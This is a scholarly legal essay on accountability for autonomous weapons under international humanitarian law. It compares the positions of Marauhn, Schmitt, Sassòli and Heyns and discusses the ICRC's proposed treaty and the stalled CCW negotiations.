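It is easier to hold a state responsible than an individual, because nobody has to prove that a particular officer had a criminal state of mind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces and must, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations. In the six-hour attack, the state would be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions even if no court could convict the commander.

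There must still be a violation, however, and the rules on attack refer to what people expected and what was feasible. The state may therefore owe the families nothing under IHL if the munition kills them during the one-hour search. The underlying problem, which Geiss (2016) identifies in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is that traditional models of accountability usually assume some control or foreseeability, and greater autonomy reduces both.

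An individual commander's responsibility for their own acts differs from command responsibility. A commander who orders an unlawful launch is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It applies if an operator deliberately launches the munition at a village and the commander knowingly does nothing. It does not extend to the weapon's actions, because a machine cannot commit a crime. At the 2014 meeting, Australia asked about command responsibility when a guided weapon unexpectedly misses its target. The doctrine does not apply if no person has committed a crime.

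Marauhn's mention of a civilian supervisor fits the statute of the International Criminal Court, which extends this form of liability to civilian superiors. They are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This is harder to prove than that they "should have known", which is enough for military commanders.

Criminal intent is the largest obstacle to Marauhn's claim that nobody escapes responsibility. The court's statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack intentionally, knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Carelessness does not meet that standard. In the six-hour attack, the commander knew that villagers would be somewhere in the area, but not that the munition would strike near them, so a conviction looks unlikely. By contrast, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case, on the shelling and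 sniping of Sarajevo, that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National military law may also punish negligence or a breach of duty.

At the meeting, Belarus raised the possibility that a state might program weapons to kill every adult in an enemy country. Whoever ordered that would plainly have intended the killings. But Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that these weapons fragment responsibility for decisions to use force, so often no single person may have the necessary intent. Artillery can also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime, but autonomous weapons probably make this more common because they leave more undecided when the commander acts.

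The programmer is the weakest of Marauhn's three examples. A programmer who deliberately made a target profile match ambulances could be criminally liable, but one who made an honest mistake years before the war almost certainly could not. ICRAC added in 2014 that software was increasingly writing code itself. It does so far more now, although people still commission and approve the software.

Civil claims against manufacturers are not a dependable substitute. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles. It also discusses no-fault compensation, under which victims could receive money without proving that anyone was to blame. The Hamburg research institute GIGA observes that regulatory discussions still largely omit technology companies' responsibilities.

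## Whether existing law is enough: Marauhn compared with Schmitt, Sassòli and Heyns

Some lawyers want new rules for autonomous weapons partly because of gaps in liability. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) reports that some participants at the March 2014 expert meeting thought existing law was sufficient. Others wanted an explicit ban, or a legal norm that requires and defines meaningful human control.

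Marauhn appears to think existing law is enough, as does Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College when he wrote on the subject in 2013. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, also defends existing law but attaches more conditions. Christof Heyns, who shared a panel with Marauhn in May 2014, doubted that it was enough.

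### Are the weapons unlawful in themselves?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) replied to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because it thought they could not comply with IHL. Schmitt accused the organisation of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. He gave the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Those attacks were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military objective in a city. But the Scud itself was a lawful weapon, because Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, Schmitt argued, even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful if armed forces use it against tanks in a remote desert or launch it from warships far from shipping routes.

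For Schmitt, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it could not discriminate in any circumstances of its intended use. The words "intended use" make this test stricter than the desert example suggests. An anti-personnel weapon meant for cities must be able to distinguish civilians from fighters. A weapon without that ability needs limits on range or time that keep it away from civilians. "Out of the Loop" (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013), which draws partly on Schmitt's reply, reaches the same general conclusion.

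Sassòli's defence depends on the assumption that people can always predict what the weapon will do, according to a summary of his talk in the ICRC's meeting report, *Autonomous weapon systems*. He reasoned that IHL binds only human beings, and that they cannot remain responsible for conduct they cannot predict. His argument therefore does not cover a weapon that learns to do things its makers did not want.

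Heyns's summary of his 2013 UN report gives two reasons why it may be wrong to deploy autonomous weapons at all: there may be no workable way to hold anyone legally accountable for what they do, and a robot should not decide whether a person lives or dies. In March 2014 he described the view that the weapons are already illegal, but he did not adopt it and assumed that some uses might be lawful. He still concluded that using them without clear accountability would be unlawful.

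That conclusion is hard to derive from IHL alone. Heyns pointed out that states had not often paid compensation for IHL violations, but this is also true of violations committed with ordinary bombs, and it does not make the bombs unlawful. His argument is stronger under human rights law, where he treated accountability as part of the rights to life and dignity.

No source records Marauhn's direct answer. In his 2013 paper, he treated drones much as Schmitt treats autonomous weapons, as lawful in principle but unlawful in particular uses, though he excluded aircraft that make their own attack decisions. His view of drones makes it fairly safe to infer that he does not regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful in themselves.

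### Can they meet the rules on attack?

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether they are one. Schmitt argued that this rule applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. He thought a machine could in theory estimate the likelihood that a person is a lawful target. Signs that the person is a child would lower the estimate, and a weapon in the person's hands would raise it. People would have to decide how much doubt should stop an attack, which is harder because more doubt may be acceptable in heavy fighting than in a quiet area.

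Schmitt also warned against idealising human judgment. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. This is good evidence that people under stress misread accurate data, but it doesn't show that a machine would have recognised the airliner as civilian. More recently, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the critics misunderstand distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

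Schmitt and Sassòli agree that, in assessing proportionality, civilian harm is easier to estimate than military advantage. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a procedure based on a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. To address military advantage, Schmitt suggested that people set a conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target, and that the weapon could then adjust this limit within programmed rules. It might accept more harm when attacking a tank if the tank were in a large concentration rather than alone, or if it were heading towards the front.

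Sassòli's objection to long periods of autonomy exposes a weakness in this. Military advantage changes constantly with the commander's plans and with operations on both sides. A weapon may detect which way a tank is driving, but not that its own commander has just called off the offensive that made the tank important. Sassòli says the machine needs constant updates unless any expected civilian harm is clearly negligible. He calls this problem the most serious IHL argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for considerable periods. It also limits what Marauhn can conclude from treating launch as the decisive moment, as the six-hour radar search showed.

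According to Wareham, Sassòli said in May 2014 that autonomous weapons would be better at evaluating military advantage, which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote in his March summary. Sassòli may have changed his emphasis, or Wareham's report may have left out a qualification. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of the three sentences about Marauhn in the same report.

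The three scholars also use different benchmarks for an acceptable weapon:

- Sassòli would compare the weapon with an average soldier, separately for each attack. Because attackers must cancel an attack that becomes unlawful, he also wants the weapon to notice changes in its surroundings as well as a person would.
- Heyns expected people to hold machines to significantly higher standards than soldiers, as the law already does with medical specialists.
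- Schmitt would compare the weapon with the attacker's other options. If a human-controlled weapon would achieve the same result with less civilian harm and no significant extra risk to its operator, the attacker may not use the autonomous one.

Schmitt's benchmark fits Article 57 best, because the article requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and does not mention an average soldier. The benchmark can also favour autonomous weapons. If such a weapon would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives, a ban would leave the attacker free to use a more dangerous one. Sassòli similarly writes that he has seen people commit so many violations in real conflicts that his first reaction to these weapons was hope for better respect for IHL. A robot does not hate or fear, and it can hold fire until the last moment because it has no instinct to save itself.

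In 2014, however, he suggested that for the time being it might be wise to use autonomous weapons only in intense conflicts against declared hostile forces, where no proportionality assessment is needed. Even then, the weapons would have to recognise surrender.

### Does the law require human judgment?

Schmitt and Sassòli, who both defend existing law, disagree about the role of subjective judgment in proportionality assessments. Schmitt accepts that setting a limit on civilian harm is very subjective, and relies on the standard of a reasonable commander. Sassòli thinks the assessment should be as objective as possible. He suspects that descriptions of it as subjective in military manuals reflect an unfortunate reality rather than a legal requirement. He would like states to agree on a formula with a list of relevant factors, but admits that the variety of situations might make this impossible.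 Marauhn's heading "Value-Based and Discretionary Decision-Making?" does not show which view he takes.

Sassòli is also the closest of the three to Marauhn on the role of people. He holds that all the rules of IHL address human beings, but that those who plan an attack may be far from it in time and place. They must define the parameters for the attack, make sure that the machine follows them and give it the information it needs. Marauhn similarly places responsibility with the people who command and launch an attack. The ICRC, too, says that IHL requires people to make assessments specific to the context. So the main dispute is about how late and how specific people's legal judgments have to be, more than about whether people must make them.

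Heyns argued in March 2014 that accountability follows control, so every state should have a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack. He conceded that people would continue to dispute what the phrase means. On the panel with Marauhn two months later, he called it a "useful starting concept" for that stage of the debate, which is compatible with Marauhn's doubts about the phrase as a finished legal test. The two differ more on whether lawyers should look beyond the law of armed conflict for the underlying duty.

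Among other sources, Heyns looked to the Martens Clause, which he thought was designed for exactly this kind of situation. Schmitt had already argued that the clause applies only where treaty law is silent. With so many treaties and customary rules now in place, he considered it exceptionally unlikely that a weapon could comply with all of them and still be unlawful under the clause. The International Court of Justice described the clause as an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology, but it did not say that the clause can ban a weapon on its own.

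Heyns also relied on human rights law, which he said applies at all times and complements IHL. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* contains a later passage from his UN work that again raises the right to life alongside IHL. Outside armed conflict, he and Marauhn have much in common, because Marauhn also relied on human rights law to object to most targeted killings by drone there. Within armed conflict, Heyns's argument faces a difficulty because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that IHL determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary, and IHL generally permits attacks on enemy soldiers. Heyns's appeal to dignity stopped short of a ban. In 2014 he said the possible effect on human dignity meant there would have to be very good reasons for deploying these weapons.

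### Are new rules needed?

Schmitt opposed a ban partly because he thought it premature. He wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, although he acknowledged supervised systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. That argument is weaker now that armed forces use loitering munitions that can find their own targets. His argument that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths is unaffected by this change, but it assumes that attackers would choose autonomous weapons when they are safer for civilians, and not just when they are convenient.

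Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, did not call for a ban either, but wanted states to agree on how several existing rules apply. They would have to clarify the accountability of producers and programmers, how to compare a weapon's performance with that of people, and what "feasible" precautions now means. In his Geneva talk he added that they must agree whether IHL covers peacetime programming that has its effects in war. Sassòli defends existing law, but if it is adequate only once states read it the same way, they still need some kind of agreement, though not necessarily a treaty. Nils Melzer, another legal expert at the May 2014 meeting, proposed that governments develop guidance for weapons reviews.

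Heyns went further in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he asked all states to stop producing, transferring, acquiring and using autonomous weapons until they had established a framework for them. In 2014 he suggested possible rules, including limits on time and place, licences for operators and controls on trade.

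| Question | Marauhn | Schmitt | Sassòli | Heyns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful in themselves? | Probably not (inferred) | Rarely | Not if people can predict and control them | Unlawful to use without clear accountability |
| Able to meet the three rules? | Probably depends on the attack (inferred) | Yes, in suitable settings | Perhaps, with updates on military advantage | Uncertain |
| Is human judgment required? | People remain responsible; the exact requirement is unclear | People must set limits and launch responsibly | People must set parameters and keep them current | Yes, with meaningful control over each attack |
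| New rules? | IHL apparently sufficient; arms control law needs adapting | No ban | Agreed interpretations | A moratorium, then a framework |

According to Singer and Neugebauer, the 2015 conference in Frankfurt (Oder) concluded overall that no new rules were needed at that time, which is close to the position of Schmitt and Sassòli. On this view, whether a weapon complies with IHL depends on its technical abilities, and failure to comply would not show that the law is inadequate. The interpretation of some rules might need to be adapted, however. The first panel was more cautious and found existing IHL sufficient for the systems of the day, which were not fully autonomous.

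The conference also relied heavily on weapons reviews under Article 36. Some participants seriously doubted that reviews would work, since many states had shown themselves willing to ignore such limits and build whatever was technically possible. The last panel's proposal to ban unpredictable systems resembled one from another panel's discussion, to ban systems able to teach themselves something unforeseen. The summary names no author for either proposal, but they show that people who found existing law sufficient could still see a use for a specific ban.

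### Marauhn on adapting arms control law

Marauhn's work on arms control makes it hard to call him simply an opponent of new law. In a 2022 interview with the Asser Institute, he said that states must adapt arms control law to new political and technological challenges. He mentioned autonomous weapons once, alongside cyber and 3D-printed weapons, and proposed no specific rule for them.

This is compatible with the view that IHL is sufficient for judging attacks. IHL mainly governs how armed forces fight, while arms control law can limit what they develop, produce or possess, and can create ways to check compliance. Marauhn had found in 2013 that hardly any arms control rules existed for armed drones. Chemical weapons show why the difference matters. A 1925 protocol had already banned their use in war, but states still negotiated the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans production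 and stockpiles and provides for inspections. Marauhn praised that system in the interview. At the 2014 meeting, Belarus remarked that if existing law were enough, states might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament.

However, the interview gives reason to doubt that Marauhn held the broader view that autonomous weapons need no new law. He observed that arms control law and IHL had developed only after catastrophes, and he wanted lawyers to manage risks earlier. He did not want to discuss only prohibitions, because he expected new technologies to keep appearing and thought the "human factor" determines whether a technology is good or bad. Heyns's suggestions about operator licences and trade controls would fit this approach, although Marauhn did not mention them.

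Renegotiating old treaties seemed unpromising to Marauhn, but he thought states could supplement them with new agreements. His example was the agreement that in effect changed the deep-seabed rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea while leaving its text formally intact. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would also add to an existing treaty, and Marauhn noted that the CCW already combines elements of IHL and arms control law. He did not say he wanted such a protocol.

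### The ICRC's proposed treaty

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, the treaty would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It would also require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

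The first ban would change the law least. The ICRC already considers such weapons unlawful, Sassòli's argument excludes them, and the 2015 conference summary proposes something similar. Marauhn's heading on cognition suggests that he too considers predictability important. A treaty could still help by requiring states to agree on how predictable a weapon must be.

The ban on targeting people would be a much larger change. Suppose an army sets up an autonomous gun to guard a fenced ammunition depot in a remote war zone, and the gun fires at anyone who enters. Schmitt's reasoning could allow this if the army had good grounds to expect no civilians. Sassòli would allow it only if the gun could recognise surrender, and Heyns would want a person to control each use of force. Under Marauhn's contextual approach, the answer would presumably depend on who might enter and what the commander knew.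 The ICRC would ban the gun whatever the context. This would give soldiers a clear rule but forbid some attacks that existing law permits.

American policy has drawn a similar line. The 2012 directive that Schmitt quotes allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, but not to select humans as targets. Senior officials could approve exceptions, and the government could rewrite the policy by itself. A treaty would remove that freedom, which helps explain why a government might accept a limit as policy but oppose it as binding law.

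The ICRC's restrictions fall between these two bans. Limits on time and area would often lead to the same result as the rule on precautions, as with the six-hour radar search. But the ICRC also suggests confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. A strict reading of this could rule out even the one-hour search, because farmland contains barns and houses. Existing law would allow that search if the expected harm was not excessive.

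States failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in Geneva in November 2026, and they are not close to adopting these rules through the CCW. Its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that most of the others want. Marauhn said in 2022 that the political climate did not favour new agreements, and the Geneva result supports his assessment.

He also credited civil society with pushing states towards the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. States negotiated that treaty outside the CCW, and a group of governments could try the same with autonomous weapons. But the United States and Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, and both opposed a binding mandate in 2026. If they also stayed out of a new treaty, the existing rules on attack would remain the main legal limits on how they use these weapons.
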